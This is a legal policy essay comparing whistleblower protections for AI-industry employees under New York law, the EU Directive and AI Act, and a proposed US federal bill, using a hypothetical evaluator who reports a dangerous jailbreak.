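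The notice rule also became easier to satisfy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Significantly Expands Whistleblower Protections Under Section 740* (2022) explains that the old law required employees to notify the employer, while the new one requires only a good-faith effort to do so and adds the five exceptions. An employee whose manager never opened her email now has a better argument that she complied. But the employer must still have had a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem, and section 740 doesn't specify how long.

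The amendment extended the deadline for bringing a claim from one year to two, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *New York Expands Whistleblower Protections*. Proskauer notes that under the old law, employees could recover back pay but not compensatory or punitive damages, and had no right to a jury trial. They can now have a jury trial, and a court can award punitive damages for a wilful or malicious violation.

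An early version of the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law, would have protected employees of large developers who reported serious risks, but the version that the Legislature passed in June 2025 left that protection out. AI employees in New York therefore still rely mainly on section 740. The omission matters less than it would in most states, because section 740 already covers dangers that break no law. But employees remain subject to its notice rule, which a clause written for frontier AI could have waived.

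### The European Directive

In the traditional European approach, as Andreadakis and Kafteranis describe it, a whistleblower reports to the employer first, goes to the authorities if that fails or there is no internal channel, and tells the public only as a last resort. Andreadakis and Kafteranis find versions of this model in British law and in the French whistleblower law of 2016. The European Commission's 2018 proposal for an EU whistleblower law kept the same order, with exceptions for employees who could not reasonably use an internal channel.

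The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* dropped the requirement to go to the employer first. An EU directive sets standards that each member state must write into its own law, in this case by December 2021. Article 10 lets people report to an authority directly or after reporting internally. Member states must still encourage internal reports, but only where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation.

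To encourage internal reporting, the Directive puts duties on those who receive reports. Companies with at least 50 workers must have a confidential internal channel and an impartial person or department to follow up on reports. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. National authorities must also acknowledge reports within seven days, with some exceptions, and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. An authority that can't deal with a report must pass it to one that can and tell the person who reported.

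If an employee reports to her company on 1 September, the company has until 8 September to acknowledge her report and until 8 December to tell her what it has done or plans to do. She can go to an authority at any point in between. SB 53 requires large developers to give more frequent updates, but it does not require the Attorney General to reply.

Unlike SB 53 and section 740, the Directive also protects some people who go public. They qualify if they first reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally, and nobody took appropriate action within the time allowed. They can go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. They can also do so if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or would be unlikely to work, for example because the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer.

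Retaliation is easier to prove in the European Union than in the United States. Once an employee shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court must presume retaliation, and the employer must prove it had properly justified grounds for its action. She is not liable for disclosing trade secrets if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. She also cannot sign these rights away, even by agreeing in advance to arbitration.

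The Directive's main limitation is that it covers only reports about breaches of EU law in certain fields, so a danger alone is not enough. Its definition of a breach is fairly broad, though, and includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without being unlawful. Reasonable suspicions of breaches that are "very likely to occur" also count. Devin Kim's lawyers would have had an easier task under that wording than under section 1102.5.

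### Article 87 and the AI Office

The Directive predates the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and did not originally list it. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. This protection began on 2 August 2026. Before then, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026), the Directive could protect AI employees only when their reports also fell within a field it already covered, such as product safety, consumer protection or data privacy.

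The EU's reporting channel opened before the legal protection took effect. In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces much of the AI Act, launched an online reporting tool for people with a professional connection to the companies it supervises. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says they can report anonymously in any EU language and attach documents. They can then use a secure inbox to follow their report and answer questions without giving their names.

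The AI Office aims to acknowledge each report within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it is the right body to handle it, according to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Feedback should follow within three months, or six in some cases. For more than eight months, however, people whose reports fell outside the fields the Directive already covered had to rely on the office's promise of confidentiality, and they had no claim under the Directive if their employer identified and dismissed them.

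The EU then amended the AI Act through its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates to 24 July, nine days before Article 87 took effect. The Omnibus did not change Article 87 or its starting date, but it postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, employees who see a company neglecting those duties may have no breach to report.

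The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office, to which employees can report. It made the office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's chatbot. The office can demand access to these systems, order a company to keep documents, and enter its premises in the EU to copy records and question staff. It can fine companies for breaking the rules and impose daily penalties on those that refuse an inspection.

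These powers make it more valuable to report to the government early. If an employee warns the office that her manager is about to delete test results, the office can order the company to keep them, but the order is much more useful if it arrives before the manager learns of her report.

Blueprint for Free Speech, a group that supports whistleblowers, praised the AI Office's reporting tool in *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* but said that such channels need enough staff with the technical knowledge to assess reports. The Omnibus now requires the EU to give the office adequate resources but does not specify how many staff it should have.

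### The dispute over internal-first rules

One argument for an internal-first rule is that the company can often act fastest. A supervisor can delay a launch or order another test the same day, while an agency would first have to find out what the model is and who controls it. Andreadakis and Kafteranis add that European countries favour internal reporting partly in the belief that it builds trust and accountability within companies.

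The rule may also prevent some mistaken reports. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives detailed instructions for growing a pathogen. A colleague with laboratory experience might see that the instructions leave out the hardest step or repeat a standard textbook. An official without that experience could spend weeks investigating, or dismiss the next warning because the first was wrong.

Leaks are a particular concern in AI because an evaluator's records may include trade secrets and a working method for getting weapons advice from a model. New York's list of public bodies includes the staff of local elected officials, few of whom are likely to be able to store that method securely. Requiring the evaluator to report to the company first reduces the number of people who see the method.

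These are good reasons for most employees to report inside the company first, but weaker reasons to deny protection to those who don't. Most employees seem to start inside anyway, as about nine in ten did in the retaliation cases under the False Claims Act. An internal-first rule therefore mainly affects the few who don't, and they are more likely than others to have a special reason for going outside, like the employee whose company's audit team was altering documents.

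The rule also gives a dishonest employer time to destroy records, prepare an explanation or remove the employee's access to the evidence before any official hears about the problem. If the manager caused the problem, the rule requires the employee to report it to the wrongdoer. The SEC rejected an internal-first rule for its awards partly for reasons like these.

New York deals with several of these objections through exceptions. The Directive deals with most of them by leaving the choice to the employee, and adds conditions under which she can go public:

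| Objection to telling the employer first | New York's answer | The EU's answer |
|---|---|---|
| People could be hurt while the employee waits | No notice for an imminent and serious danger | She can report directly, or go public if the danger is imminent or manifest |
| The employer could hide evidence | No notice if she reasonably expects concealment | She can report directly, or go public if evidence may disappear and an authority has little prospect of dealing with the breach |
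| The supervisor is responsible for the problem | No notice if she reasonably believes he knows and won't correct it | She can report directly, or go public if the authority itself may be involved |
| The employer could dismiss her | No exception, but her report to the supervisor is protected | She can report directly, or go public if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation |
| The employer could delay | It gets only a "reasonable opportunity" to correct the problem | She doesn't have to wait for the company before going to an authority |

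The most important exception missing from New York's law is one for fear of dismissal. An employee who expects physical harm can report without first telling her supervisor, but one who expects to be fired must still tell him and rely on a lawsuit afterwards. The lawsuit has some value because section 740 protects the notice itself, but a dismissed employee may lose access to the records that a regulator would want to see.

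To rely on an exception, an employee must also predict how a judge will later view her situation. She may be fairly sure that her supervisor will ignore her but have no proof. If she goes to an agency first and the judge disagrees with her, she loses section 740's protection for government reports. Some employees will tell their supervisors despite the danger, and others may tell nobody.

A fixed waiting period would be more predictable but could be far too slow. If the EU had required employees to wait for the company's feedback, a report made on 1 September might not reach an authority until 8 December, and the company could release the model in that time. New York's undefined "reasonable opportunity" can be as short as the danger requires, but the employee has to guess how short.

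The Directive's approach of letting employees choose where to report first seems better for AI. Companies that want to hear about problems first can encourage employees to come to them by answering reports quickly and protecting the people who make them. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends deadlines like the EU's because people who expect no response often don't report. It also favors New York's danger standard, which covers dangers however they arise, over California's list of catastrophic risks. An AI law could combine New York's standard with the Directive's choice of where to report.

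Requiring employees to report internally first is a crude way to address the remaining concern about leaks. A shorter list of government recipients, all with secure systems, would keep the details of a dangerous jailbreak away from unprepared offices without requiring employees to alert the company first. The AI Office's encrypted inbox is closer to this approach than New York's long list of public bodies.

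### The test case in New York

Section 740 would not normally apply to an evaluator in California, so suppose she works in the company's New York office. In version A, where she warns only her supervisor, she has a strong claim because Section 740 protects reports to a supervisor and she doesn't need to show that anyone broke a law.

The company's best argument may be that the danger is not yet "specific", particularly if it hasn't decided whether to release the model. Her case would be stronger if she had objected to a planned release or to a decision to leave the safeguards unchanged, because either objection would connect the danger to something the employer was doing. Unlike under SB 53, she doesn't have to estimate whether more than 50 people might be hurt, and a salesperson or individual contractor who found the same jailbreak would have the same protection.

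An employee could still find it harder to win in New York than in California. Section 740 lets the employer defend itself by showing that it acted for other reasons, without the clear and convincing evidence that California requires. If a court decides that her case had no basis in law or fact, it can also order her to pay the employer's legal fees.

In version B, she goes straight to a government body and is much less certain of protection. She can argue that the danger is imminent if the company plans to release the model tomorrow, but that argument is weak if the release is three months away. She could instead show that her supervisor had already seen the results and refused to act, but not if he was still considering them.

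Emailing her supervisor in the morning and calling an agency in the afternoon would not solve the employee's problem either. That would protect an accountant under Dodd-Frank, but in New York the company could say it had no reasonable opportunity to correct what she reported. If she is unsure how the exceptions apply, her safest course is to tell her supervisor first, keep a record, and give him a short deadline tied to the release date.

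### The test case in the European Union

The evaluator in California can use the AI Office's tool, because the AI Act covers companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But according to AIWI, the Directive's protection against retaliation is for people whose contracts come under EU law. SB 53 wouldn't help her either, because its list of protected recipients doesn't include foreign regulators. If the company identified and dismissed her, she might have no claim in California or the EU.

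If she instead works for the company in Paris under a French contract, her report must concern a breach of EU law for the Directive to protect her. The test case assumes that the company has broken no law. If that remains true and no breach is likely, the Directive doesn't protect her in version A or version B, however serious the danger is.

The AI Act makes that assumption harder to maintain. According to the European Commission, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A company that knew of her jailbreak and released the model without better safeguards could be breaching the duty to reduce risks. In a guide to whistleblowing under the AI Act, Koivula and Koch include a breach of these duties among their examples of what employees can report.

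The AI Act's duties are also broader than SB 53's in some respects. METR (2026) puts the usual EU threshold at 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's. It describes the EU's target risks as those with a "significant impact", with no minimum number of deaths, and includes harmful manipulation alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

The timing of her report still matters. If she finds the jailbreak during testing and the company is working on a fix, there may be no breach and none likely to follow. If managers have decided to release the model anyway, she can argue that a breach is very likely. If they intend to use the model only inside the company, Koivula and Koch doubt whether the AI Act covers the risk at all.

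If she has good grounds to suspect a breach, version B is the easier case. The Directive treats a report to an EU body like one to a national authority, so she can use the AI Office's tool without telling her employer. If the company finds out and dismisses her, the court must presume that her report was the reason.

Her protection in Version A is less certain. The Directive protects internal reports made "in accordance with Article 7", which refers to the company's official channels and procedures. She told her supervisor, and the company could argue that a conversation with him did not count as using those channels. The Directive elsewhere defines internal reporting as any communication of a breach within the organisation, which supports her. France could also choose to protect more than the Directive requires. To be safe, she would have to send the same warning through the official channel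 too.

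## The federal AI whistleblower bill, and where a report goes when no AI regulator exists

An employee in the European Union can report a dangerous model to the AI Office, which can inspect companies and fine them. The United States has no such office, and no federal whistleblower law written for AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect both internal and government reports, but it wouldn't create a regulator to act on them.

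### Who and what the bill covers

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business. It would therefore protect a nurse who reported a dangerous diagnostic model at her hospital, and it would give a salesperson at an AI company the same protection as a safety researcher.

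The bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A security vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. The employee doesn't have to show how much harm the theft might do, so Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board about weak security would fit this definition well. A report about a jailbreak would not, because a jailbreak gives the user harmful answers rather than the technology itself.

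An AI violation can be a breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, whether it threatens national security or people's health or safety. The bill requires employees to have a reasonable belief, a stricter standard than the good faith Luskin describes.

The protected recipients are:

- a supervisor, or anyone else working for the employer whom the employee reasonably believes can investigate or address the misconduct
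- an appropriate regulatory official, the Attorney General, or a regulatory or law enforcement agency
- any member or committee of Congress

The bill's rule for reports to colleagues is more lenient than California's. If an employee takes her concern to a company lawyer who has no power to investigate, the bill still protects her as long as she reasonably believed the lawyer had that power. Like SB 53, the bill omits journalists and outside evaluators.

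An employee who reports that a company has broken SB 53 would not be reporting an AI violation under the federal bill, because SB 53 is a state law. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to add breaches of state AI laws to the definition. They point out that states are legislating on AI much faster than Congress.

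### An untested phrase

Gitau and colleagues object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond". The Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees, protects reports of a substantial and specific danger regardless of how the employer handled it. Courts have interpreted that standard for three decades. The AI bill would make the employee show both that there was a danger and that the company's response was inadequate. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, and the company could defend itself by pointing to almost anything it had done.

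The phrase is useful, although Gitau and colleagues see no clear benefit in it. It distinguishes dangers that a company has neglected from those it has under control. Developers look for dangers in every new model, and their staff may already be fixing many of the ones they find.

Employees often can't tell which kind of danger they have found. An evaluator may know what a model can do but not know that executives have just ordered new safeguards. The reasonable belief standard helps her, but she still needs grounds for what she believes about decisions other people made in private.

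### From complaint to remedy

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary has made no final decision after 180 days, and the employee's bad faith didn't cause the delay, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. She would have to show only that her report contributed to the retaliation, as in nuclear cases since 1992.

An employee may have only 90 days to start a claim under the bill. The bill allows a lawsuit up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after the employee learns the important facts. Gitau and colleagues take this to mean whichever is later, with an absolute limit of ten years. But she must first complain to the Secretary. The bill borrows the procedure for complaints from the airline whistleblower law, which normally allows 90 days, and doesn't set a different deadline. A court could hold that an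 employee who waited four months had lost her claim, much as Paul Somers lost his under Sarbanes-Oxley.

An employee who wins would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The bill combines Sarbanes-Oxley's complaint route with Dodd-Frank's double back pay. Legal 500 notes that the bill offers no whistleblower awards like the SEC's.

It is unclear whether these remedies cover equity. Suppose a researcher earns a salary of $300,000 and loses her job shortly before $1 million of her equity vests. After a year out of work, she could recover $600,000 in double back pay, but she might have to litigate for years over the $1 million. Sayidali and colleagues warn that a court might consider the value of a private company's shares too speculative to award. They think one sentence naming the loss of equity as a form of retaliation would settle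 the matter.

The bill also doesn't fine employers. Gitau and colleagues propose a penalty of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. That would deter a large developer far more than California's $10,000 penalty, although a judge would need a way to keep the fine proportionate when the retaliation was minor.

Under the bill, employees could not waive their rights in any contract, including an agreement to arbitrate before seeking relief. Sayidali and colleagues object that this helps only people who have already spoken up. They cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The report found that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable.

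They want an AI version of Rule 21F-17, the SEC's ban on agreements that stop employees from contacting it, and so do Gitau and colleagues. One case under that rule in fiscal year 2024 ended in an $18 million penalty. But an AI version would need an agency to enforce it, as the SEC enforces Rule 21F-17.

### The defence bill and the House draft

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment adding nearly identical protections to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extends protection to contractors, but Grassley's original bill already covers independent contractors.

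The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, with its own whistleblower clauses. According to Sayidali and colleagues, all three proposals use a reasonable belief standard, protect internal and government reports, and bar employers from imposing arbitration in advance. They still consider Grassley's bill the strongest.

The House draft would also have created new legal duties whose breach employees could report. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), it would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo two outside audits a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators. A company that ignored these duties could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day. If such duties were in federal law, an employee could report a breach without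 having to argue about whether a danger was substantial or the company's response appropriate.

Obernolte and Trahan later divided the draft. Eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The duties for frontier developers went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, which would require incident reports, reviews by independent verification organisations and plans for managing severe risks.

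### What pre-emption could take away

The House draft would also have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". If Congress overrode all of SB 53 without passing Grassley's protections, the evaluator in the test case would lose her strongest claim.

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code would probably survive, because it applies to every industry and doesn't regulate how anyone builds a model. But AI employees could no longer use it to report breaches of SB 53 and would need an equivalent federal duty to cite.

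By November, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state AI laws less strict than the federal one (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. That version would be safer for employees, provided that whistleblower protections are compared separately from the laws' other rules, because a federal law could have stricter audit rules than California's but weaker rules on retaliation.

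President Trump has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department and other agencies to identify and challenge state laws they considered onerous, as Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) report in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida replied that an executive order can't block the states.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

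Senator Chuck Grassley's bill went to the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions. Twenty-two groups urged the committee's chairman to support it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that avoids a recorded vote. A single senator can block such an attempt by objecting, as KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) explains.

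The attempt to pass Grassley's bill failed, since Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November. Legal 500 doesn't name anyone who objected. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked two attempts to fast-track AI safety bills that month, but this doesn't show that they also blocked Grassley's.

The whistleblower clause had a better chance of passing as part of the defence bill. On 1 December, Congress was still negotiating the final version for fiscal year 2027 and had not settled whether to include the clause. In September, Senator John Kennedy said of AI legislation in general that passing a bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections and probably also in the weeks after them, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

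If the defence bill leaves out the clause, Grassley's bill will expire with the current Congress, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 with Democrats in control of both chambers.

### Who could act on the danger

Nuclear inspectors could take a retaliation claim to the Department of Labor and a safety problem to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Grassley's bill would give AI employees only the retaliation claim. A Labor Department judge could find that an evaluator had good reason to fear a biological attack and order the company to rehire her, but could not order the company to withdraw the model.

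Grassley's bill borrows the procedure for airline employees' retaliation complaints but changes who is notified. Under the airline procedure, the Labor Department must send the allegations to both the employer and the Federal Aviation Administration. The bill instead requires notice to the people named in the complaint, including the employer, and there is no AI regulator to notify.

Several other federal bodies could do something with a report about a dangerous model:

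| Body | Does the bill protect a report to it? | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Yes | Question the company, hold hearings or pass a law |
| Justice Department | Yes | Investigate and prosecute breaches of federal law |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Yes | Demand documents and act against misleading claims |
| Commerce Department's AI centre | Uncertain | Test the model, if the company gives it access |
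| Commerce Department's export control officials | Probably | Restrict foreign access to the model |
| Super Intelligence Force | Uncertain | Consider the danger in its assessment of AI risks |

The Commerce Department's AI centre may be the civilian office best able to understand an evaluator's report. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it early access to unreleased models, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done since 2024 (Lau and Frame, 2026, *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If an evaluator reported a jailbreak, the centre's staff might be able to reproduce it within days. By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

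But the centre depends on voluntary agreements and can't order a company to delay a release. It also sets standards and tests models rather than regulating companies. A company could therefore argue that the centre is not a "regulatory or law enforcement agency" and that an employee who reported to it had no protection. Congress could remove the doubt by naming the centre in the bill.

The Commerce Department has a stronger tool in its power over exports. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public use. The department rescinded the controls by the end of the month. The government can therefore take a frontier model off the market quickly. But lawmakers from both parties questioned the legal basis for the controls, and a legal technology company sued. An employee also can't know whether officials would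 impose such controls in response to her report.

The FTC could help where a company has misled its customers. In October it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The agency could use an employee's proof that an advertised safeguard doesn't work. The Justice Department would also need a suspected breach of law, and the test case doesn't involve one.

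President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force in October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The FTC's chairman is one of its vice-chairs, so a warning could reach people with power, but the force's announced task is to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The month before he created it, Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", so an employee might wonder how the administration would treat hers.

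Congress is the easiest recipient to find for a report, and it may become more useful. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to use members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to assess the causes of AI incidents. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats will also control subpoena power from January. A subpoena could reveal whether a company ignored a warning, but probably not before a release planned for next week.

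Under a draft law Anthropic circulated in October, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal court to block a model, but only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

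The evaluator's discovery could meet that test if the model was close to release. But the draft would override SB 53, and safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the draft could make dangerous models harder to block than under current law. Anthropic responded that it would revise the pre-emption clause and reconsider the thresholds.

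### The company may be the only one able to stop a release

Suppose an evaluator finds a dangerous jailbreak ten days before a release. Her supervisor, or someone above him, can postpone the release that afternoon. A member of Congress can write to the chief executive, but their staff would first need to find someone who understands the test results.

When no AI regulator exists, an internal report is the one most likely to prevent harm, because only the company is certain to have the power to stop a release in time. This is a stronger argument for protecting internal reports than the surveys of whistleblowers provide, because it would hold even if most employees preferred to go to the government.

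Without a regulator, the company's answer is also harder to trust. If the supervisor says a new filter blocks the jailbreak, the evaluator can check this only while she still has access to the model. Nobody outside the company can check it without the company's permission. Under Grassley's bill, the first outsider to decide whether the company had responded appropriately might be a Labor Department official hearing a retaliation claim, long after the release.

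A report to the government is worth protecting even if the recipient can't act in time, because it creates a dated record of what the employee said that the company doesn't control. Investigators could later use the record to show what the company knew, and executives who know it exists may respond to the concern more carefully. But this is a weak check compared with an official who can ask for the model and test it.

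### One office for every report

The Institute for Law & AI recommends that any federal bill include a formal process for receiving reports, such as a hotline or a designated government office. An AI employee would then know whom to call, and the office could store reports securely and hire people who understand them. Whistleblower laws in transport already direct an agency to set up a process for reporting security problems.

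The Institute suggests choosing an agency that already handles sensitive information about AI security. In 2025, it thought the natural choice was the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. That choice looks better after the events of June 2026, because the only legal power that has been used to take a frontier model off the market falls within the bureau's field.

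The Institute also raises the possibility of making this office the only legally protected channel, which would do more to guard trade secrets. If the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring someone with access to them. Public details of a dangerous ability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

Taken literally, though, a single protected channel would leave employees who tell their supervisor first unprotected. They would be in Somers's position after *Digital Realty*, but without Sarbanes-Oxley as an alternative. Secrecy doesn't require excluding them, because an employee who tells her supervisor about a jailbreak has revealed nothing outside the company. Congress could designate one office for government reports and still protect internal ones.

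Relying on one government office to receive reports is also risky, because its head might be hostile to the warnings or close to the companies, and employees would have no other safe recipient. Congress could reduce that risk by also protecting reports to a few of its own committees that can handle secret material. The office would also need the power to act on reports. If it could only record them, employees might think they had dealt with a danger when they hadn't.

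### Trade secrets and the immunity of 2016

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to protect. A model's weights easily qualify, and an evaluator's test results may also qualify. Someone who wrongfully discloses a trade secret can face a lawsuit or criminal charges.

The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act covers both, but only for people who report a suspected violation of law in confidence to an official or a lawyer.

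If an evaluator gives her test results to a federal prosecutor in confidence because she suspects a crime, she has immunity even if the prosecutor finds no crime. If she gives the prosecutor the same results because she fears an attack but suspects no crime, the Act may not cover her.

Grassley's bill doesn't clearly solve this. It calls a failure to respond to a danger an "AI violation", but it doesn't make that failure illegal, so a report about it may still not concern a violation of law. It stops employers from using contracts to remove an employee's rights, but trade secret law applies even to people who have signed no contract. The bill also protects only "lawful" acts, so a company might argue that it doesn't protect an unlawful disclosure of a trade secret. A court might reject that argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but few employees would want to take that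 risk.

Congress could extend the immunity to any confidential government report that the bill protects. That wouldn't help companies steal from each other, because the employee would still have to tell an official or a lawyer. Until then, she can reduce the risk by describing the danger in general terms and leaving out the jailbreak and the model's design, but an official may find a vague warning easier to ignore.

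### Evaluators, presumptions and going public

Some of the changes AIWI and CARMA want would help people other than ordinary employees. The bill wouldn't cover a researcher at an independent evaluator such as METR if an AI developer retaliated against her, because she works for the evaluator. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone whom a company has given access to a private AI system under a written agreement.

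The Sarbanes-Oxley Act shows the risk of defining covered employees too narrowly. More than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the law were dismissed, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary rather than the public company. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010. Covering outside evaluators of AI systems would also require different remedies, since double back pay doesn't help someone the developer never paid. A developer is more likely to retaliate against evaluators by cutting off their access, and a court may be reluctant to order a company to keep giving a particular outsider access to its systems.

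Gitau and colleagues also propose that courts presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer proves otherwise. For most employees, this is a sensible response to suspicious timing. But an evaluator who reports a danger every month would always be within the 90 days, so her company would have to disprove retaliation whenever it disciplined her.

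Their most direct response to the lack of an AI regulator is to protect employees who go public when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. That exception could be very wide at present, because if no federal body can stop a release, an employee could argue that reporting to any of them is futile. A competent office would make that argument harder to sustain and give employees less reason to publish a dangerous jailbreak.

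### The evaluator's two reports

In version A, the bill covers the evaluator as an employee and her supervisor as a recipient of reports. Help with a biological weapon is plausibly a substantial and specific danger.

But the company could argue that she reported a danger, not a failure to respond to one. If her supervisor was the first person she told, nobody had yet had a chance to respond, and her dismissal came too late to be the failure she reported. She would be better protected if she had also objected to weak safeguards or a release date that left no time for a fix. A court might accept that the company had already failed by planning the release without adequate tests.

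SB 53 avoids this problem because it protects reports of the danger itself. If she works for a frontier developer in California, it remains her best claim, and Grassley's bill would not override it. She could also bring a federal claim for double back pay. A contractor or salesperson who found the same jailbreak would depend much more on the federal bill.

In version B, she goes straight to a government body. The phrase could hurt her even more here, because a company can hardly fail to respond to a danger that nobody has told it about. It could in effect require her to report internally first, without the exceptions in New York's law for imminent danger or concealed evidence. She would have a good case if her supervisor had already seen the results and approved the release, but she might have none if only she had seen them.

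The bill would protect her if she reported to a member of Congress or the Federal Bureau of Investigation, but they may not be able to judge the results quickly. The Commerce Department's AI centre could judge them, but she would be less sure of protection. Whichever she chose, the company might sue her over trade secrets, because she does not suspect a breach of law.

Gitau and colleagues propose deleting "failure to appropriately respond". This would give her a strong retaliation claim in version A, and also in version B if she chose a recipient that the bill clearly covers. She might then win back her job and twice her lost pay, but the company could still release the model on schedule.
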